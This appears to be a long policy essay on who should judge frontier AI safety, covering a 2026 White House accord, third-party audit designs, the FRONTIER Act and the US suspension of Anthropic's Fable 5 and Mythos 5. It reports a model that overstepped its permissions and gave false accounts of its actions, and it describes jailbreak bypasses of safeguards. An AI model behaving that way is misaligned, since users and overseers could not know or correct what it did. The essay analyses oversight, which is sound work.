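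Finally, companies can sign a pledge now. Congress is deadlocked over AI, Trump opposes legislation, and a treaty would need agreement among governments that did not all sign the closing statement of the Paris summit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the September agreement "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). At the G7 summit a few months earlier, AI executives had also proposed that governments share some of the oversight with companies through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society help set the standards and that someone can enforce them.

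Whether a pledge is better than nothing depends on what follows it. Several supporters of the Seoul commitments saw them as a first step. Backers of the September 2026 pledge disagreed about what should come next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and stressed that it was only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took him to mean that nothing more was needed. If politicians come to share that view, a pledge could delay the firmer rules that Amodei and others say they expect.

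### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest version of the developers' case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Trump posted the document, one page of text and one of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social, on 29 September 2026. He signed it, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had too, but they are not among the accord's signatories.

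The signers open the accord with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then promise "four layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. The accord had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the companies agreed on several at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table below matches the dates given in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, to the four layers.

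| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed to in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and keep them from hacking into systems | To announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and see that staff fix any problems | To form the team by 31 December 2026 |
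| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | To hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To have directors oversee the work and receive the reports | To "aim" for a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Each signer has promised to hire an outside auditor within about three months of signing, which goes further than the Seoul commitments. Those only required companies to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". A new law would almost certainly have taken longer to bring in auditors. It will also be easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has kept most of its 2024 promises.

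The accord is weaker in other respects. None of its four layers includes a threshold or a promise to hold back a dangerous model. The auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. This makes the audit a compliance review, which a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Some of the promises also required little change, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had adopted several of the practices before they signed.

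The December dates leave gaps. The auditors have to be in place by New Year, but Stan notes that they have no deadline to finish. The companies have no deadline for fixing what the auditors find, either. They promised to meet regularly to settle common standards, without setting a date, and in Mascellino's paraphrase they allowed that it "may eventually make sense" to turn the measures into law. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

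A company that ignores the accord also faces no stated penalty, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them, so the public, whose opinion is supposed to keep the company honest, might never see even a damning audit.

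### A model that failed its maker's tests

On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the best evidence so far that a company's own judgement can bind it. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to the Wall Street Journal account in *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

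Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what it had permission to do and one of how it reported its own actions. The two faults are worse together, because if a model working unsupervised oversteps its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did, its user may never find out.

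OpenAI ran these tests itself, applied its own standard and gave up a planned launch. It had a financial reason to go ahead, since Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. The case is evidence that a company will sometimes fail its own model, even when it has a strong incentive to pass it.

This is still only one case, and OpenAI made the decision under unusual pressure. The Hugging Face break-in had already embarrassed the company. According to Duball, the day after OpenAI confirmed the decision, the New York Times reported that the company had ignored security concerns staff raised months before the break-in. Launching a more deceptive model that autumn would have brought very bad publicity. Defenders can accept this, because they expect reputation to discipline companies. But the decision is then weaker evidence of how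 a company behaves under less scrutiny.

The verdict was probably easy, too, because OpenAI could compare the model with its predecessor and see that it had got worse. Anthropic had no such simple comparison when it judged whether Mythos 5 could replace a world-leading weapons specialist. OpenAI also seems to have applied an internal standard of good behaviour rather than one of its published thresholds for severe risk, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision and cannot hold the company to the same standard next time. The delay was short. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

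### The argument from conflict of interest

Critics of self-certification don't have to show that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic is dishonest. Their argument needs only these premises:

- **Interest:** the judge gains from a pass.
- **Vagueness:** the standard is loose enough for an honest judge to reach either verdict.
- **Secrecy:** outsiders cannot see enough of the evidence to correct a wrong verdict.
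- **Alternative:** someone else could judge at least as well.

If a developer has a stake in the result, the commitments are vague and the evidence is secret, the developer will probably pass some models that a disinterested judge would fail, and nobody outside the company will know which ones. In that case, if another body could make the judgement instead, it should.

The premises depend on one another. A judge with nothing to gain would apply a vague standard too harshly about as often as too leniently. If the standard were sharp, a biased developer would have to lie to certify a model that fell short, and most people are much more reluctant to lie than to give themselves the benefit of the doubt. And if outsiders could see all the evidence, they could at least expose a generous verdict.

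Each of the claims about developers as judges has decent support. Wheeler states the general worry in *The empty national AI policy framework*: "Power does not regulate itself." On interest, Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On vagueness, the best evidence is the companies' own frameworks, whose standards for passing a model are purely qualitative. On secrecy, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who complained before the accord that "no independent auditors verify their safety claims".

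An example with invented numbers shows how much a modest bias could matter. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are unsafe. A judge with no stake in the result passes 2 of the unsafe models and 72 of the 80 safe ones, so about 1 in 37 of the models that pass is unsafe. A developer that tends to give itself the benefit of the doubt passes 10 of the unsafe models and 78 of the safe ones, which raises the proportion to about 1 in 9.

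The developer's refusals, however, become more believable. The disinterested judge fails 18 unsafe models and 8 safe ones, so 69% of its refusals are correct. The developer fails 10 unsafe models and 2 safe ones, so 83% of its refusals are correct. People sensibly trust an admission that costs the speaker money. That is a good reason to believe OpenAI about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it gives no comparable reason to believe a company that passes its own model.

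### What the defenders reply

One reply to the concern about self-interest is that developers have no real interest in certifying a dangerous model as safe, because doing so would harm them too. Their staff and directors live in the same world as everybody else, and a catastrophe could ruin the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Huang told the White House gathering that "safety is how trust is earned".

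Developers do share in both the gains and the losses from a release, but unevenly. A company keeps much of the gain if the release goes well, but if it goes very badly, the company can lose no more than everything it owns, and other people bear the rest. A pandemic like COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as a benchmark for its higher biology threshold, would do damage well beyond the value of any AI company. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as saying that developers make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people".

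Staff who fear the consequences may not be the ones deciding, as the report of ignored warnings at OpenAI suggests. The accord's internal team and board committee could help if they turn out to have the power to stop a launch. But directors have a duty to the company, and even a committee independent of the managers has an interest in the company's success.

Other defenders concede the conflict of interest but argue that developers must make the judgement because no one else can. The law similarly allows a judge with a stake in a case to hear it if no other judge can. The US Supreme Court relied on this rule in *United States v. Will* (1980) to decide a dispute about federal judges' pay, in which every federal judge had an interest. Trump's remark about the difficulty of getting into the models amounts to the same argument. Defenders who argue this way accept the premises about the developer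 and dispute only the claim that there is an alternative.

The reply that nobody else is competent to judge may be the defenders' best, but it justifies less than they want. It holds only until somebody else is competent, and OpenAI's own blueprint names areas in which the government already knows more than any company. The argument is also partly self-fulfilling, since outsiders find it hard to become competent judges of models they cannot examine. Even where developers must judge their own models because nobody else can, that does not justify doing so in private.

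Defenders answer the premise of secrecy by pointing to what developers publish, which critics have used well. Mowshowitz, for example, could agree with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 while doubting its tests because the company had explained both. A developer that published nothing would avoid that kind of criticism.

But a company can publish its reasons without publishing enough for readers to check them. It chooses which results to include, and the details an expert would need to reproduce a biology test are often the ones that would help an attacker. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government agreed a voluntary framework for frontier models with the large developers in August 2026 but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company has followed those rules.

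None of these replies disputes the premise that the commitments are vague, and defenders would struggle to do so because they want the flexibility. If tests change faster than rules, a precise standard will often be out of date, and a developer needs room to use its judgement. But a biased developer can use the same room to pass a model it should fail. The minimum internal standards due on 31 January 2027 could narrow that room if the six companies make them precise and let outsiders read them. However, the companies will write the standards themselves, and in December they promised only to have them in place.

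## The case for independent auditors

Some critics of self-certification would let companies keep writing their own safety frameworks but have an outside party check their claims. Investors already rely on a similar arrangement. A company prepares its own accounts, an outside accountant examines the books behind them, and people who never see the books can trust the figures a little more.

Auditors would help most with secrecy, because an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can see test details that are too dangerous to publish. Auditors should also have less to gain from a release than the developer does, though how much less depends on who hires and pays them. They can do little about vague standards unless their job includes judging the standards.

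### Three jobs for an outsider

People use the word "audit" for several different things. A company's framework might promise to run an uplift trial before each release and to hold the model back if it helps novices too much with a harmless laboratory task.

In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the company kept its promise to test the model before launch, record the result and get the approvals its safety framework requires. The reviewer can certify that the company did these things, but the model could still be dangerous because the test may have been a poor one.

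In an independent model evaluation, outsiders test the model themselves, perhaps by repeating the trial with their own volunteers or by attacking the safeguards. They can certify a result for one version of the model under stated conditions. If they find no dangerous ability, other testers, or the same testers with more time or access, might still find one.

In an adequacy review, an outsider judges whether the company's promise was good enough. The laboratory task used to test the model may not resemble the hard part of making a weapon, or the company may tolerate too much help from the model. The public wants to know whether the company's approach keeps the risk acceptably low, and a favourable adequacy review comes closest to showing that. It is also the easiest to dispute, because experts have no agreed standard for "acceptable", and it means little without evidence that staff follow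 the company's framework.

### How a compliance review would work

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain how a company could voluntarily commission a compliance review. They expect staff who know that someone will check to follow the company's safety framework more closely, and they note that employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers. Directors, customers and governments would also learn from the review whether the framework works in practice.

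Independent auditors would also show a developer whether a competitor was keeping its commitments. If they confirmed that it was, the developer would find it harder to invoke a marginal-risk clause.

Independent reviews have drawbacks. Reviewers see sensitive material, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also cost money and take up managers' time, which may be difficult for smaller developers. A reviewer who wrongly passes a company creates a false sense of security. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, or because a delayed launch would reduce the company's value and perhaps their own pay.

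No existing profession is well suited to the work. The paper compares six kinds of firm on five criteria. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) rate highly for risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and handling secrets, but poorly for knowledge of AI. Firms that specialise in testing frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the technology but had never done a compliance review when the paper came out. Consultants, law firms, security auditors and firms that audit everyday uses of AI also have gaps. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour teams, such as an accounting firm with an evaluation firm as its subcontractor.

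They sort the evidence into four layers:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers.
- **Procedural:** internal reports, process documents and approval emails.
- **Operational:** staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs of how a task is done.
- **Technical:** the models themselves, test results and system logs.

With each layer the findings become more reliable and a leak more damaging.

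Reviewers also need to turn a broad promise into something they can check. In the paper's example, a company wants its safety case to stay accurate after release. The reviewer could check for specific controls, such as two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the threats and a meeting after each release. Whether each control is in place is a yes-or-no question, but two employees can monitor a safety case badly, so how much the reviewer learns depends on the quality of the controls.

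Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three designs. In the minimalist design, a Big Four firm reads the structural documents and grades the framework's promises as they stand. The company announces that the review took place but doesn't have to reveal the result. It delays nothing because of the review and orders another whenever it likes.

In the "more ambitious" design, an evaluation firm joins the accountants, and they also read procedural documents, interview staff and use a short list of controls. The company repeats the review every year and publishes the overall result, while governments and major customers get a private summary report. The company also delays certain activities until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive design adds more specialists, all four layers of evidence and a public summary report.

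Homewood and colleagues think a leading company could manage either of the first two designs for its first review. But the minimalist version would give outsiders almost no assurance, since outsiders would know only that a review had happened. Homewood and colleagues also concede that reviewers who see only structural documents may miss gaps between policy and practice. Even in the comprehensive design, the company decides in advance which failings are serious enough to delay anything.

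### Auditing the whole company

Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, proposes a more demanding plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). Auditors would verify a company's claims and also compare its practices with regulations and the industry's best practice, which would combine all three kinds of review. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain business if such audits became common.

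The plan covers whole companies because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the overall danger. A public chatbot may be well defended while staff use an experimental version with fewer restrictions. Engineers may give a model a new tool, or loosen a filter, a week after the auditor tests it. Good safeguards on the product achieve little if a thief can copy the model's weights from the computers used for training.

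Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion warrants, whether or not it is favorable. An auditor could therefore establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between paperwork and practice; anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
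| 2: moderate | Months; a partial view inside key models, samples of logs, full safety cases, interviews across departments | The company's own test results hold up, and staff followed the release rules | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
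| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Level 1 already exists, and the paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first examples. In January 2026, the paper predicted that level 2 would become practical by about mid-2026 and that levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

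The level of audit needed depends on what one suspects the developer of. At level 1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At level 2, they can detect sloppy safety work and cherry-picked test results, the failings to expect from an honest developer that gives itself the benefit of the doubt. Catching deliberate deception takes level 3 or 4. The conflict-of-interest argument requires only that developers be biased, so level 2 audits would address much of it. If governments suspected developers of lying, they would need kinds of audit that nobody had yet carried out when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

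### Who has agreed to audits

Homewood and colleagues reported in 2025 that two signatories of the Seoul commitments, Anthropic and G42, had promised compliance reviews of their frameworks. OpenAI had made a narrower promise, to have outsiders audit its security controls.

In April 2026, Anthropic extended the role of outsiders by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

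OpenAI went further on 15 September 2026 by supporting a legal requirement for independent audits. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supported this and other parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had backed state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work.

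The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two audit duties. The first applies to "large" developers, which over the previous three years took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

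The second duty, an adequacy review, applies only to "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) that only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models need this treatment.

A very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization" with a licence from the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess the developer's framework, governance and safeguards at least every six months, including the risks from models that only the developer's staff use. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days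 to judge whether the proposed fixes are enough.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Verifiers could not block a release themselves. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers that broke the audit rules would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

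None of this is law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill with Lori Trahan and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to committees on 23 July 2026 and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. For now, the six companies in the White House accord are hiring auditors on terms they set themselves.

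### Who chooses, pays and publishes

In all these arrangements, the developer chooses who assesses it. Brundage and colleagues warn that this has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The approval power of Anthropic's trust is a modest safeguard, since the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The FRONTIER Act would limit the choice of adequacy reviewers to licence-holders. It would also let the Commerce Department order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one, which should discourage verifiers from being lenient with their clients.

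Payment is harder to fix, because even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may hope that the client will come back next year. Financial auditors have a rule of thumb that no client should supply more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but frontier AI has too few clients for that. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It could take on other kinds of work, but consulting for the same companies would create a new conflict. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

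The cost of audits matters much less, at least for the biggest companies. Annual level 2 audits at $1 million each would cost $3 million over three years. That is 0.03% of the $10 billion a company must spend on AI in that time to count as "very large". The time researchers spend answering the auditors' questions may well cost more.

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to the unredacted records, systems and staff they reasonably need, though a developer could make compliance auditors work on its premises and restrict note-taking. A verifier would have to disclose any important limits on what it saw. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. But access to records helps only if someone kept them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful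 step but warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

Auditors also worry about lawsuits. They are much poorer than the companies they examine, so the threat of being sued could lead them to turn down the riskiest models, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. They would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence".

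This protection is very broad but oddly incomplete. A verifier that was merely careless would owe victims nothing. Yet the immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so it would not seem to stop a developer from suing over a critical report that hurt its share price. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases hopes for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, that accountability would come mainly through the licence. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act.

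None of the proposals clearly gives auditors a right to publish their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It could remove trade secrets and dangerous details but would have to justify each redaction. For adequacy reports, officials could challenge excessive redactions, and the developer could not completely hide unfavorable findings because the Commerce Department would already have the report.

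### Auditing a weak framework

Even a perfectly independent auditor may certify very little if the framework is weak. At Google DeepMind, for example, a compliance auditor could confirm that the right people met, read the safety case and found the risk acceptable, but could not tell them they were wrong. A company with a strict framework and one with a lax framework could receive identical clean reports. The lax company might even get its clean report more easily because it had promised less, so audits could lead companies to make fewer promises.

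Homewood and colleagues accept that compliance reviews can become box-ticking when commitments are vague. They suggest that reviewers list every promise that was too vague to check, and that companies replace optional wording with firm conditions. Anthropic's framework, for instance, stated that the company "may" consult outside experts before a final decision; the framework could instead specify when the company must do so. Publishing the list would embarrass a company with a weak framework, but the company could ignore it.

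Brundage and colleagues reply that their auditors would apply regulations and the industry's best practice as well as the company's own rules. They admit that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. Best practice does not help much either, because so few companies build frontier models that it may just be whatever those companies already do. The paper therefore mentions proposals for governments to set a tolerable level of risk and let private bodies work out how to meet it.

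Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for all large developers' frameworks, and verifiers would judge the very large developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer doesn't write that standard, but it is extremely hard to apply. For example, a hypothetical model with benefits worth $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion. With a 3% chance, the expected damage would be $300 billion and the model would fail. No test available today can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the verifier would rely on judgement, much as the developer does now, but would have less to gain from a pass.

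## The case for government review

Every audit measures a model against a limit that somebody chose. The voluntary arrangements let companies decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act would give that decision to private verifiers. Supporters of government review think the choice belongs to the public, who would bear most of the harm. They want elected governments to set the limit, even if companies or auditors do much of the testing.

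### How much danger is acceptable

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) bases this argument on the history of nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. Their article is mostly about military AI, but its main point applies to any dangerous technology. The article relies on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk.

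Starr argued that scientists can estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would hurt, but that how much of that risk a society should accept depends on its values. He thought a technologist's job in a democracy ends with the estimate, and he regarded technical experts who also make the decision as a mark of an autocratic society.

For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. His design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards. Even people who dispute these figures can check a reactor design against them.

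Even a figure like that leaves a choice about values. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people at once. Both cause an average of 100 deaths a year, far below the 30,000 that Starr's upper bound would allow in a country of 300 million people. Many people would still find the second technology much more frightening, and no evaluation can show whether they are right to.

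Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI companies for taking over the decision about acceptable risk without saying how much harm they would accept. Engineers grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed, and the strictest of the four usual levels allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The companies' frameworks contain nothing comparable. They also object to how an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases. Traditionally, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit that someone else has set, but Google DeepMind also used it to help set the limit its own systems would be judged against.

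One difficulty with this argument is that nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics comparable to the long records of pump and valve failures that reactor engineers can draw on. A parliament could vote for a limit of 1 in 10,000 but would have no way to find out whether a model met it. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that safety engineers should assess a particular use in a particular setting, as aviation regulators approve a particular design of aircraft. That works for an AI system that selects military targets, but less well for a chatbot that anyone can use for almost anything.

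They don't think governments automatically do better, either. They criticise the Pentagon and the UK's AI Security Institute for adopting the same general capability tests that the companies use. They also warn that military classification, added to corporate secrecy, makes independent scrutiny even harder.

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, made a similar demand in a letter to the US Senate on 16 September 2026, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further. Some of the signatories disagree with Khlaaf and Myers West about which dangers matter. The letter describes AI's risks as "plausibly existential", while the two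 researchers consider such talk speculative and think it helps the industry. Both groups still oppose letting companies choose the limit.

A more detailed proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), followed in November. It recommends a public scale of hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Standards officials, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards. Officials would only have to agree on which abilities require which safeguards, without calculating the probability of a disaster. Companies' thresholds already work this way, but under this proposal the government would set them.

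### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 episode

The US government overruled a release decision by Anthropic in June 2026, before the government had published any such standard. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two were the same model with different safeguards, and only a small number of partners who defend important software could use Mythos. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so the safety of a general release depended on Fable's safeguards.

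Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Outsiders offered rewards for defeating them had spent more than 1,000 hours trying. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards for a wide range of tasks, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran most of its evaluations in-house and concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The US government had also helped to attack the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

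At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring an export licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

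The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The administration maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

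Anthropic obeyed the directive but complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' models could find without any bypass. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would "essentially halt" their new releases.

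This is partly a marginal-risk argument, since Anthropic was comparing Fable with models already on the market. An official who believed in an absolute limit on risk could reply that Fable isn't safe just because other models are also unsafe. By that standard, the official should have acted against the other models too, but the order covered only Anthropic's.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 export law and on rules against supplying foreign military intelligence. The department had long told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export as long as the underlying technology stayed where it was. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department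 lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again, but Fable remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, having delayed the full launch at the government's request.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect and block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier succeeds against the technique over 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models could find them, and every model tested could match Fable's one demonstration of exploiting a flaw.

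CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on rules for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

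### What the override achieved

The episode shows that a developer does not always have the final say. An official outside the company took a flagship product off the market with one letter. Anthropic then changed its safeguards and promised the government more access before future releases, along with staff and computing power to help with testing. The Seoul commitments could not have forced it to do either.

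It is much less clear whether the order made anyone safer. Anthropic's evidence suggests the gain was small, because the fix blocked one way to get abilities that were available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have known something it didn't disclose. But if CAISI did admire the old safeguards, the department's own experts thought well of protections that its secretary had found inadequate.

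Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision to a House committee in July. He testified that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. According to S&P Global (2026), he also admitted that other departments had not reviewed the order, but said the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

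A published standard would have helped both sides. The new classifier's figure was 99%. On the engineers' scale, a system that works just over 99% of the time reaches only the second-lowest of four levels. That may be enough against a technique that exposes minor flaws, but far too little against one that unlocks the model's full hacking ability. Because nobody had announced a required figure beforehand, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had passed a test or negotiated its way back.

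After the episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have been useful in June, but the companies are writing the standard they hope officials will use to judge them.

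The government also issued its June order over cybersecurity, not biology, although Anthropic had been less sure of its judgement about biology. In one exercise in the system card, six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalists beat all three specialists in plant disease, which suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise.

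### Who can set limits, test and block

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order on government testing of frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) required officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

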